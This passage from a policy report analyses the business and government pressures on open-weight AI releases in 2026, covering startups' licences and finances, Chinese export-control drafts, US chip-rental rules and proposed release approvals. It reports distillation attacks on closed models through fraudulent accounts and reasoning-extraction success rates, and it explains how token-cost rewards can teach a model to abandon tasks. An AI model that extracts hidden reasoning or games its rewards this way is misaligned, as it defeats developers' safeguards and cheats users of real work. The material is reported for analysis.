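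Under the earlier modified licence, a carmaker would have to pay to run the weights in its own data centre, whereas under the Large 4 licence it pays nothing and Mistral charges hosts instead. Mistral has become a host itself, which probably explains the change. In August it began selling access to other developers' open models, starting with Z.ai's GLM (Kitson 2026, *Mistral to host external models, GLM first*). Mistral's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* describes plans to build up to a gigawatt of computing capacity by 2030, a hundred times the power of the 10-megawatt cluster on which it trained Large 4. With that much capacity to fill, Mistral's interests would look more like Amazon's than like those of a company that only makes models.

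Mistral can afford the release because investors have paid for it. In *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*, Mistral announced a €3 billion round at a valuation above €21 billion, led by Samsung, with the state of Luxembourg among the new investors. Franzen reports that the main training run took about two months on 4,000 Nvidia chips, or roughly 5.8 million chip-hours. At an assumed $4 per chip-hour, the run cost about $23 million, less than 1% of the round, not counting staff, failed experiments and the later training.

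### What companies pay for when the weights are free

A bank can download and use Large 4 without paying Mistral, but it needs at least four current data-centre chips to run the model. It also has to connect the model to its own systems, train it on its own documents and keep it running. Mistral sells help with all of this, as well as computing power and finished software. It has more than 125 large corporate customers, including Airbus and HSBC.

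Many customers want to be sure they won't lose access to a model, and nobody can switch off a copy they already hold. *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that banks, manufacturers and healthcare firms ask for "business continuity" above all else, according to Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science. They had seen the risk in June, when an American export-control directive forced Anthropic to suspend two models for nearly three weeks.

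Stock also questioned whether companies could trust Chinese open models, two months after Mistral had started hosting one, GLM. Hosting it is partly consistent with that doubt, because running GLM on European servers keeps the data in Europe and prevents a Chinese supplier from cutting customers off. But it does not remove any unwanted behaviour hidden in the weights.

Private deployment means running a model on the customer's own machines. The developer must give that customer the weights but need not publish them. Mistral Medium 3 was closed, for example, but Mistral still offered to install it on customers' premises. Published weights give customers some extra reassurance, because they can test the model before signing a contract and can hire another company if Mistral raises its prices or goes out of business. A contract can provide part of that reassurance too. Demand for private deployment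 from governments and banks is therefore a weaker reason to publish weights than developers' marketing suggests.

### Z.ai and MiniMax on the stock market

Z.ai shows how much private deployment can earn. It listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026, followed the next day by the Shanghai developer MiniMax. Their prospectuses showed unusually clearly how companies that publish weights make money.

| | Z.ai | MiniMax |
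|---|---|---|
| Period | First half of 2025 | First nine months of 2025 |
| Revenue | 191 million yuan ($27 million) | $53 million |
| Main source | Private deployment, 85% | Consumer apps, 71% |
| Other source | Cloud access, 15% | API and business services, 29% |
| Net loss | 2.36 billion yuan ($330 million) | $512 million |

Z.ai lost about 12 yuan for every yuan of revenue. Much of MiniMax's reported loss was an accounting charge on investors' shares. Excluding that and similar items, it lost about $186 million.

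Neither company had much financial reason to keep its language models closed. Z.ai's cloud business brought in about 29 million yuan in six months, while the company spent about 1.6 billion on research and development. Even if Z.ai had lost every cloud customer by publishing its weights, the lost revenue would have been less than 2% of that spending. It also earned almost no gross profit on cloud access, while private deployments had a gross margin of about 59%. MiniMax made most of its money from Talkie, an app for chatting with invented characters, and Hailuo, which generates video. Downloading one of MiniMax's language models did not give a rival those users. At the time of the listing, MiniMax had published language models but kept Hailuo's video models private.

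Z.ai and MiniMax were both less open in the past. Z.ai published some early models, kept its GLM-4 flagship closed in January 2024, and released GLM-4.5 under the MIT licence in July 2025. MiniMax sold only closed models until January 2025, when it published its first weights a few days before DeepSeek released R1, so R1 can't have caused that decision, though it may have encouraged MiniMax to keep publishing weights.

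Z.ai has kept releasing its flagship models for free since it went public, though shareholders might be expected to object. It released GLM-5 under the MIT licence a month after listing, and GLM-5.2 was the best open-weight model in the world in June. Z.ai followed it with GLM-5.3 in August, according to Forlini (2026), in *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam*. Z.ai is a better test than most companies of whether shareholders will end free releases, because it had both public shareholders and a leading model. But its lead was small, and Kimi K3 overtook it within weeks.

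MiniMax tightened its licence in April 2026, when it published the weights of M2.7 but required written permission for commercial use. Businesses could use its earlier M2 models freely. Zhang reported that MiniMax announced another open release in August. Going public has not led either company to stop releasing its weights, though it may have made MiniMax more careful about who profits from them. Moonshot and DeepSeek plan to go public in 2027.

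The pressure on Z.ai to close its releases will probably grow. Forlini found its models among the most used open models on OpenRouter in October, so the company has more hosting business to lose than it did in early 2025.

### Reflection's promise

Reflection began in March 2024 by making AI tools for programmers. Its founders, Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, came from Google DeepMind. In October 2025 it raised $2 billion at a valuation of $8 billion, with Nvidia as a leading investor, to build open models in the United States. By April 2026 Laskin put the valuation at $25 billion, though Reflection had not yet released a model. Investors were paying for the promise of open models, which may also have helped the company recruit. The forecasting company FutureSearch counts about 230 staff, up from about 60 a year earlier.

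Reflection published the weights of Beam on 16 October 2026 under Apache 2.0. The model has 501 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active. Marshall (2026), in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*, reports that the company trained it to finish tasks in fewer tokens by reducing its reward for each unnecessary token. Antonoglou warned that a model trained naively in this way will "just learn to not solve the task".

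A made-up example shows why. Suppose a correct solution earns 1 point and each attempt loses 0.3 points for the tokens it uses. A model that succeeds in 20% of its attempts loses 0.1 points on average by trying, so it does better to give up immediately and score about zero. A model that succeeds 80% of the time gains 0.5 points on average by trying. The developer therefore has to make the model good at the tasks. Reflection did this with four weeks of trial-and-error training on 10,500 Nvidia chips. That stage took about 7 million chip-hours, more than Mistral's main training run.

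Beam is efficient but not especially capable. FutureSearch gives it 30 points on the version of the Artificial Analysis index used in October, which ranks it tenth among open-weight models, and it scores 18 on the December version. In Mistral's comparison, Beam solved 3% of Terminal-Bench tasks and Large 4 solved 41%. Mistral is a competitor and chose that comparison, but Beam is also well behind on the general index.

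Reflection's business depends on charging customers for something other than the weights, because Apache 2.0 lets hosting companies serve Beam without paying Reflection. Partners such as Baseten set their own prices for the model, and Reflection's own service was free during the public test. In May, Reflection agreed to supply models to the US Department of Energy and the Department of War, which have good reasons to run models on their own networks. Laskin makes the same case to companies, saying, "The only way to own intelligence is, by definition, if it's open" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2*).

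FutureSearch estimates that Reflection spends about $150 million a month, or $1.8 billion a year, on computing rented from SpaceX, and has a further $1 billion contract with the cloud company Nebius. Either side can end the SpaceX lease with 90 days' notice, so Reflection could cut its spending quickly, but it would then have much less computing to train a better model. For now, investors are paying for Beam, so a disappointing second model would threaten Reflection's open releases sooner than lost API sales would.

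### Thinking Machines decides case by case

Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines in early 2025. Its first product, Tinker, was a paid service for fine-tuning other developers' open-weight models. Good free models, including the company's own, increase demand for Tinker because customers pay to adapt them.

Thinking Machines released an open-weight model, Inkling, in July 2026. It reportedly used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to produce some of the early training data. If so, Moonshot's decision to publish Kimi K2.5 saved an American competitor some of the work of building Inkling.

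Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) cautioned that later models might not be open. Murati was at OpenAI in 2019 when it initially withheld the full version of GPT-2 for fear of misuse, and Axios thought she might take the same release-by-release approach. Thinking Machines has so far continued to release open models. Its newer one, Inkling 2 Small, scores 31 on the index, 5 points more than Mistral's flagship.

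### Do start-ups close as they grow?

The table sets out what each company did.

| Company | Early approach | Later changes |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Open | Closed flagship in 2024, open flagship from 2025, hosts need a licence from 2026 |
| Z.ai | Partly open | Closed flagship in 2024, open flagships from 2025 |
| MiniMax | Closed | Open from 2025, stricter licence for M2.7 in 2026 |
| Reflection | Closed coding tools | Open model in 2026 |
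| Thinking Machines | Paid fine-tuning service | Open models from 2026 |

Openness seems to win startups attention and money, as is commonly claimed. Mistral became known through its first free model, and Reflection more than tripled its valuation on a promise of openness. All five startups published more in 2025 and 2026 than they had before, while their costs were rising, so the related claim that growing costs and customers lead startups to close fits only 2024.

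The quality of the best free alternative explains the timing better. In early 2024, Mistral and Z.ai had flagship models that were clearly better than any people could download, and they closed them. A year or two later, free Chinese models were so good that a start-up with a slightly weaker closed model would have struggled to sell it. By this reasoning, a start-up would be most tempted to close again if it built a model well ahead of Moonshot's latest release. Z.ai's conduct in June counts against this a little, but none of the five start-ups has had a large lead since 2024.

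Pressure to earn money has mainly affected startups' licences. Mistral and MiniMax both tightened their terms in 2026 but still released the weights. Stricter terms harm people who run models themselves much less than a closed release would, but companies that host the models may have to pay and could pass the cost on to customers.

In contrast, Arcee, a small San Francisco company, moved its first in-house language model from a license that restricted commercial use to Apache 2.0. It then spent about $20 million of the roughly $50 million it had raised in total on training its Trinity models. Despite that expense, it released Trinity-Large-Thinking, a 399-billion-parameter reasoning model, under Apache 2.0 in spring 2026. VentureBeat noted that Chinese developers were turning back towards closed models at the time.

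Like Meta, Arcee had already spent the training money when it chose the licence, so the choice depended only on later sales. Few customers would have paid a little-known company for a closed model that was weaker than free ones, but an unrestricted American model gave businesses a reason to hire Arcee. The company could choose differently if it ever had a large API business to protect.

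## Beijing: whether China will keep allowing open releases

Chinese companies publish four of the five best open-weight models, and the Chinese government could stop all these releases with one order. So far it has allowed them. In October 2026 it proposed requiring an export licence to release a top model's weights, but promised to grant these licences almost automatically.

### What the state gains

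Open models have improved China's standing. Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy, wrote in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that DeepSeek's R1 showed China was closer to the leaders in AI than the world, and probably many Chinese officials, had thought. Alibaba's Qwen models then put Chinese technology into everyday use at companies in many countries. Webster thinks some of these users may come to see China more favourably, and some may buy from Chinese cloud companies.

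Fortune (2026) reported in June that Chinese open models were popular in many developing countries because they offered good performance for the price. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission on China, Luong (2026) argued that more users produce more modified versions, which attract more users. The US government also helped the adoption of Chinese models in June when it barred foreigners from Anthropic's best models. Neil Shah, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, told Fortune that this was "a great move for China", which is behind the cutting edge but has its own chips and software.

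Free models also limit what American companies can charge. Webster suggests that Chinese leaders may like this as a response to American chip controls. Those controls give Chinese developers another reason to release their models openly. The developers are short of chips, and they can use more of them for training when foreign companies host their models.

Open releases also help China's chip industry. DeepSeek's free software makes Huawei's Ascend chips easier for other companies to use, and chips are the part of AI that Beijing most wants to build up. MERICS (2025), a German research institute on China, found that chips received the heaviest state support, while model developers received less direct help. Companies and their investors pay for most of the training, so open models cost the state little.

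Beijing could keep some of these benefits if it allowed foreigners to use Chinese models only through hosted services, and cloud revenue might rise. But a foreign bank that won't send its data to China couldn't use new Chinese models, and Chinese companies would need far more chips to serve the remaining foreign users.

### Official support and the July meetings

China's government endorsed openness before modern language models existed. Its July 2017 New Generation AI Development Plan used the phrase "open source and openness", although Webster notes that the phrase then meant shared software and research in general. The August 2025 "AI Plus" plan called for a thriving open-source ecosystem and encouraged universities to give students credit for contributing to it. But China's July 2023 rules for generative AI commit the state to "equal emphasis on development and security".

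Potkin (2026), in *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*, reported for Reuters on 7 July that China's Ministry of Commerce had led meetings over the previous month with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Two of her three unnamed sources said the participants discussed limits on the most advanced models, both closed and open. The limits might apply only to future models, and it was unclear whether they would take effect. One source said officials also discussed restricting who can fund AI start-ups and making it an offence under national security law to leak proprietary AI technology.

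*China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*, a brief from the news service OODA Loop, describes the consultations somewhat differently. In its account, officials wanted to stop Western companies from acquiring Chinese technology and promising start-ups, and they discussed limiting the transfer of key training data. If that is right, published weights were only one of several concerns, and perhaps not the main one.

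Reuters found a more detailed idea in the summary of a roundtable that Chinese legal experts had held in May. The experts proposed three tiers for open-source AI:

- Developers of basic tools would make a simple filing.
- More advanced technology would go through a security review.
- Developers could not publish the most sensitive frontier models, or could release them only within China.

An official journal of the Supreme People's Court published the summary, so the proposal had some standing, but the experts were advisers with no power to make rules.

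Ten days after the Reuters report, President Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He told the audience to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing", and many people took this as a decision in favour of open weights. Webster thinks they read too much into one line. The first of the four views on AI that Xi presented was about openness, but in the second he called for stronger risk awareness and for keeping AI secure and controllable. He ended by calling for better measures against loss of control.

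Companies kept releasing model weights. Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights on 27 July, and in August Alibaba, which had attended the ministry's meetings, released the weights of a Max model for the first time.

### What might change officials' minds

The government can stop a Chinese company from publishing weights, and it allowed the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Webster concludes that officials did not regard any of these models as an unacceptable risk. He then asks what they might find unacceptable in a later model.

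Webster doubts the common suggestion that the Communist Party will eventually restrict open models for fear that opponents could use them to get around censorship and organise a revolt. A dissident would still have to reach people, and the platforms that reach large numbers of Chinese citizens verify users' identities and monitor their posts, so the authorities could probably trace a campaign whether or not AI wrote it. Developers also train some political restrictions into the weights, and China closely regulates AI services hosted in the country. Running the most capable models at full capacity can take hardware worth millions of dollars. If discontent became too widespread for the police to contain, Webster argues, the party would be in danger with or without AI.

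The hardware point is the weakest part of this argument. Alibaba's Qwen4-35B-A3B runs on a single graphics card and writes well enough for political leaflets, and anyone with some skill can fine-tune a downloaded model to discuss forbidden subjects. But the dissident would have to distribute the leaflets, so Webster's main point still holds.

Webster thinks hacking is a more likely trigger. A criminal can use a Chinese model against a Chinese power company as easily as against an American one. He considers it "entirely possible" that this danger will lead Beijing to tighten control, but thinks it hasn't yet. American and British government testers rated the hacking ability of recent Chinese models well below that of the leading models.

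The Reuters report supports him on this. Two of the sources said that Chinese authorities were deeply worried about Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at exploiting software flaws, and feared that Washington might use it against China. The founder of the Chinese security company 360 has said that China needs its own Mythos. If a Chinese developer built one, officials would have reason to keep it private, because criminals could use a published model against Chinese systems and China's own hackers would lose an advantage. Publishing it would also help people who defend those systems, but they could get access without a public release.

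Overall, Webster concluded in August that Beijing wanted both openness and control and had not decided how to balance them. His inference from past releases may give officials too much credit. They may have allowed a model because they had weighed its risks, or because no procedure yet required anyone to review it.

### The October draft

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's catalogue of controlled technology exports (MOFCOM, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026). Companies may not export technologies in the catalogue's prohibited category and need a licence to export those in the restricted category. The ministries invited comments until 15 November.

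The catalogue would cover only some models. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, gave examples of the criteria: more than 10^26 operations of computation, more than 2 trillion parameters, or ability that ranks in the world's top ten. It did not explain whether a model must meet one of these or several, which matters for models like Kimi K3.1 Pro. With 2.8 trillion parameters, Kimi is over the size limit, but it is probably under the computation limit. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter for each token of training text. Kimi has 104 billion active parameters, so it would reach 10^26 operations only after about 160 trillion tokens, more than four times the amount Alibaba disclosed for Qwen3.

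The treatment of a model in the restricted category depends on how it reaches foreign users. The table is based on a Ministry of Commerce spokesperson's answers to reporters.

| What the developer does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sells access through an API, website or app | Not an export of the model |
| Puts a lightweight version on users' devices | Not an export of the model |
| Publishes the weights | Export, with a near-automatic licence |
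| Runs the model on its own cloud abroad | Export, with a near-automatic licence |
| Installs the model on a foreign customer's servers | Export, apparently with an ordinary licence |

The draft controls exclude technology that is already public through open release or academic papers, so they would not affect the Kimi and DeepSeek models that people can download today.

Oddly, a company that wants to install its best model at one foreign bank would need more permission than a company that gives the same model to everybody. It could avoid the extra permission by publishing the weights first. This suggests that officials want to keep the benefits of open release and know in advance what companies are about to publish, and that keeping Chinese models from foreigners is not their main concern.

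A near-automatic licence would not help a model in the prohibited category. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), that category would include the core technology of models trained on key sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve national defence, core government work or critical infrastructure. The data rule would apply to models of any size, but it would probably cover few of the models that companies now publish unless officials define sensitive data very broadly.

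The rules on hacking could matter more. The draft would prohibit the export of technology for AI-driven generation of malicious code and restrict technology for AI-assisted discovery of software flaws. A good general-purpose programming model can do some of both. Its developer couldn't publish it if officials classified it as malicious-code technology, but approval would be almost automatic if they classified it only as a general model. Webster's most likely trigger would take legal effect through this classification.

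Part of the system is already in force. Since 16 October companies have had to register before exporting any of the listed technologies, including by licensing them for use abroad, and must describe the technology, its purpose, the recipient and the expected price. Six days later Yuyuan Tantian reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed their open releases, without naming the models. It also said AI companies could carry on "with their commercialization efforts as usual" (translated in Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*). The new system did not delay the best open-weight model in the world, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot published on schedule in early November.

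It is also a poor explanation for Alibaba's decision to keep Qwen4-Max closed later that month, since the draft would have made publishing easy.

The ministries do not appear to have issued a final version of the AI rules by early December. An earlier revision, on battery and gallium technology, took about half a year. The commerce ministry asked for comments on 2 January 2025, as Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* recounts, and put the changes into force that July. At the same pace, the AI rules would take effect around April 2027.

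### Other ways to stop a release

Developers lose control of a model's weights once they publish them, as Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, so any government control has to work before the upload. Apart from the export catalogue, Beijing's existing legal tools are not well suited to controlling weights before release.

The 2023 rules for generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it launches a chatbot that could influence public opinion. The rules don't cover a company that develops a model without offering it to the Chinese public, so they don't directly prevent it from posting weights on an American website. But they give officials some leverage, because Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot all need permission to run their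 assistants in mainland China.

China also reviews foreign investment for risks to national security. In April the state planning agency ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders. Such an order keeps foreign buyers from acquiring a company's staff and unreleased models, but it doesn't stop a company from releasing its model openly. Under the security review in the May proposal, officials would examine the model itself before publication. They would need to decide which tests it must pass and who runs them.

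Officials may not need a formal rule to stop open releases. DeepSeek wants to list in Shanghai and Moonshot in Hong Kong, and both depend on the goodwill of Chinese regulators. If an official told either company to hold back a model, it would probably comply, and outsiders might never learn why. So when a Chinese company keeps a model closed, the reason may not always be commercial.

### Is openness a settled strategy?

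The best argument against Webster's view that Beijing is undecided is what it did after he wrote. Luong had already described China as "all in" on open-source AI in March. In October, after months of consultation, officials had a convenient opportunity to restrict open weights, but instead they put open release on the list of exports that deserve easy treatment. Yuyuan Tantian even defended openness on safety grounds, arguing that testing a model costs far less than training one, so published weights let many more researchers and governments look for dangers.

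Catherine Thorbecke reads the same draft less favourably in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026). She thinks Beijing is making clear that it can shut off the supply of models, though it is not doing so now. Once every major release needs a licence, officials can turn an automatic approval into a slow one without passing a new law. Chinese researchers have called the state's management of the catalogue "weak" in work summarised by Personal Learnings, which also describes the system as opaque and slow. That makes it hard for companies to plan around a promise of easy approval.

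The catalogue's history is another reason to expect tighter limits. China added battery manufacturing technology to it in July 2025, and the introduction to CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) interprets this as a sign that China was confident it led the world. Chinese companies could still sell batteries abroad but needed permission to export the methods for making them. For AI, the equivalent would be selling API access while keeping the weights in China. The October draft already makes this distinction, and its top-ten criterion applies to the models that China would have most reason to guard.

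If this is how officials think, open release is a strategy for a country that is behind. It wins users from stronger American models and gives rivals little that they lack. Kimi K3.1 Pro still trails the best closed model by about 13 points on the Artificial Analysis index, so by this reasoning openness still makes sense. A Chinese lead would change that, but Beijing would also need enough chips to serve the foreign users who now run Chinese models on other people's hardware. Neither the lead nor the chip supply seems close in December 2026. Beijing could much sooner refuse to license a single model with exceptional hacking ability, and under the October draft it could do so without changing its policy.

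## Washington and Brussels: chips, distillation and release rules

Western governments can't stop a Chinese company from publishing a model, but they can make its next model harder to build, restrict who uses its models in their own countries, and set rules for what Western developers publish. By December 2026 the United States had limited Chinese developers' access to rented chips but was still debating whether to restrict their models. Congress was also considering bills that would let the government block American releases. The European Union already had rules for open models, with an exemption that covers few of the most capable ones.

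### Chips rented abroad

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In May 2026, American officials issued guidance, summarised by Hogan Lovells, confirming that the restriction also covers Chinese companies' foreign branches. But a Malaysian company could buy Nvidia's chips and rent them to a Chinese developer over the internet. In November, the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls announced a rule to stop this (BIS, 2026).

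The rule took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence for advanced chips if the seller knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Mistral trained Large 4 on 4,000. A Chinese developer can still rent a small cluster without a licence, which is enough to serve some customers but too little to train a flagship model in reasonable time. The rule counts connected data centres together, so splitting the work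 between them doesn't avoid the threshold.

Data centres that already provide more than this to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts many American-owned buyers. Some data centres in Asia are already looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones.

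The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. That is the worst case, since the government could grant some licences. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters, in November, but one source said the rule could delay it until early 2027 or later.

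Longer intervals between releases widen the open-closed gap even if each new model is no further behind at release than the last. Suppose every Moonshot flagship is 4 months behind the best closed model when it is released. If Moonshot releases one every 6 months, its best model is 7 months behind on average and 10 months behind just before the next release. If it releases one every 12 months, those figures rise to 10 and 16 months. Moonshot can narrow the gap by improving a model between major releases, as it did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models may fall up to 9 months behind.

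The effect on the open frontier also depends on other developers. Kimi K3.1 Pro will stay available, and Amazon's Ergo is 8 or 9 points below it. If Moonshot's next flagship came six months late, the frontier would probably not advance until an American company published a better model. The rule would therefore probably slow the frontier for a while and then put an American company in the lead.

The Commerce Department argues that a ban on shipping chips achieves little if the same companies can use the chips remotely. Morrison Foerster objects to some of the department's claims about the legality of past rentals, and warns that the rule affects a wide range of industries. The rule gives Chinese developers another reason to move to Huawei's chips. It may also strengthen Moonshot's case for publishing weights, because it probably doesn't cover a Western host that runs Kimi for its own customers.

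### The dispute over distillation

Developers short of chips can save some of the work by training on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, few enough for each account to look like an ordinary customer's. Anthropic acknowledged that distillation is legitimate and that laboratories routinely use it on their own models, but it objected to the false accounts and to competitors copying its work without permission.

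The dispute intensified in July, after Moonshot launched Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, said the government had information that Moonshot "distilled Anthropic's Fable" to develop the model. Egypt Independent reported that Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's enterprise business, had already denied accusations of distillation in an interview with Chinese state media. In a statement translated by CSET, China's commerce ministry called the American claims baseless and argued that they did not account for how little time had passed between releases.

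The ministry has a point about the timing. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, about five weeks before K3, and had to suspend its two best models for nearly three of those weeks. In that time, a developer could use Fable's answers in the last stage of training, but could hardly build a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from them. Even if Kratsios's claim is true, it may explain only a small part of K3's ability. In September OpenAI also accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026).

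How much Chinese developers depend on distillation matters more for the open frontier than whether Moonshot broke the rules. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, quotes a US official who called distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers disagreed and gave as much credit to engineering, algorithms and data. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents and found many examples of distillation, but the ones it describes are mostly small. In one, university researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the translations to further train an Alibaba model. The documents show that distillation is common in China, but training a flagship model takes vastly more data than these examples used.

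The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) argues that distillation also lets the copying company use fewer of its own chips, because the American company's servers produce the data. It adds that once one Chinese developer has absorbed a capability, others can distil it from that developer's model. Open weights make this especially easy, and American developers such as Thinking Machines have reportedly done it too.

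American developers have meanwhile made distillation harder, mainly by hiding their models' reasoning, because other models learn more from it than from the answer alone. OpenAI found that models trained on exact reasoning generally did better on hacking tests than models trained on summaries of it. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) estimates that the company had cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%.

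OpenAI followed in November with stronger safeguards against distillation. In automated tests, attempts to extract the model's reasoning about an earlier request succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra's original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning about the current request, the success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026). OpenAI was also acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week.

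These figures may overstate the effect on Chinese developers. Anthropic can count only the collection it detects, and real attackers may try methods that OpenAI's tests didn't include. Martindale (2026) points out in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that a developer can also buy records of other people's conversations with a model, which is much harder to stop. But a source told The Business Times that better safeguards were part of the reason for GLM-5.5's delay. That is the best evidence so far that safeguards are slowing a major Chinese model.

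Kimi K3.1 Pro is a weaker test, because it came out only eleven days after Anthropic's announcement and Moonshot must have collected most of its training data earlier. If the next Chinese flagship models also arrive late or disappoint, distillation probably mattered a lot, though its effect will be hard to separate from that of the chip rule.

Unlike the chip rule, these defences affect every developer that learns from closed models, including American and European start-ups. They would make the best open-weight models less capable overall and favour publishers that can distil a strong model of their own. Meta, for example, distilled Muse Glimmer from its own Muse Spark, so it doesn't need access to Claude or GPT.

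### Whether Americans may use Chinese models

The US Treasury Secretary has suggested blacklisting Moonshot, but the government doesn't appear to have done so by early December. In mid-November, Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) still called for sanctions on Chinese laboratories that distil American models, and for Congress to pass the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. She argues that these measures would allow more time to develop American models safely. China has threatened countermeasures if Washington constrains Chinese models.

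Hansen's proposed blacklist is the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what American companies can sell to a listed firm but doesn't stop Americans from downloading its models. Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025, and 17 months later it had the best open-weight model in the world. The Treasury's sanctions list is much harsher, because it bars Americans from doing any business with a listed company.

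Even sanctions might not cover a plain download. Interconnected cites Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, who doubts that courts would let the government prohibit the use of freely published weights. Courts might treat a download as a transfer of information, which sanctions law exempts. The Commerce Department can also block transactions with companies from "foreign adversary" countries that it considers a security risk, but downloading a file without signing or paying for anything may not be a transaction.

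A host that pays Moonshot a share of its revenue is clearly doing business with the company, so sanctions would hurt Kimi K3 much more than DeepSeek's models, which hosts can sell without a contract with DeepSeek. American hosts would probably replace Kimi with another Chinese model or with Ergo. An American hospital with its own copy of K3 might be able to keep using it.

In the earlier example of an open release, Moonshot gained $100 million a year by publishing its weights and collecting 30% of resellers' sales. If American hosts and customers account for 60% of every amount in that example and sanctions cut them off, the gain falls to $40 million. Moonshot would still gain from publishing, but it would have less money to train its next model.

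Supporters of restrictions have reasons besides intellectual property. Anthropic warns that developers release distilled models without safeguards that match the models' abilities, and CNAS points out that China's security services have adopted models from DeepSeek and others. But a US restriction would have little effect on criminals or foreign governments. It would mainly affect law-abiding American businesses, many of which use these models because they are cheap. Stanford HAI calls Chinese open-weight models "unavoidable" in the global market.

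A ban would lower the best open model that an American company could legally use from Kimi K3.1 Pro to Ergo, while companies in Brazil or India could continue to use Kimi. The open frontier would not move at first, but it would advance more slowly later if Moonshot lost enough revenue to slow its training.

### What American developers may publish

The Trump administration has officially supported American open models since its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan treats them as strategically valuable because they could become global standards in business and research. It leaves the choice between open and closed release to developers and proposes helping start-ups and universities get computing power.

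Export law also favours openness. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule requiring export licences for the weights of advanced closed models (Hogan Lovells, *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*). The rule didn't apply to published weights. The Trump administration never enforced it, and the chip rule of November 2026 formally abolished the export category for weights.

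Other policies now point towards tighter control. An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order says it does not create a licensing requirement, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) argues that it has become one in practice.

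For example, OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6, a closed model, to a small group of approved partners at the government's request while officials examined it. OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington and made what Altman called "many changes". The government approved a public release on 9 July, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*.

A 30-day review would add at most a month to an open model's delay, less than Meta usually waits. The harder problem is that officials can't correct a mistake with an open model as they can with a closed one. If Anthropic had published the weights of the two models it had to suspend in June, the government's order would have had very little effect.

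Suppose, with invented numbers, that reviewers see a 5% chance that a model will enable attacks costing $2 billion a month, and that they would discover the attacks after one month. If the company hosts the model, reviewers can order it to stop, so the expected harm is $100 million. If the weights are public, the attacks might continue for a year until defences improve, raising the expected harm to $1.2 billion. If the release is worth $500 million to users either way, careful reviewers would approve the hosted version and reject the open one. Adding filters to its own service wouldn't help the company win approval for the open version.

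Congress may make approval mandatory. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three major proposals as of 4 December, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Main differences |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Lori Trahan, House) | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Adam Schiff, Senate) | Approval required before an advanced model's release |
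| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties |

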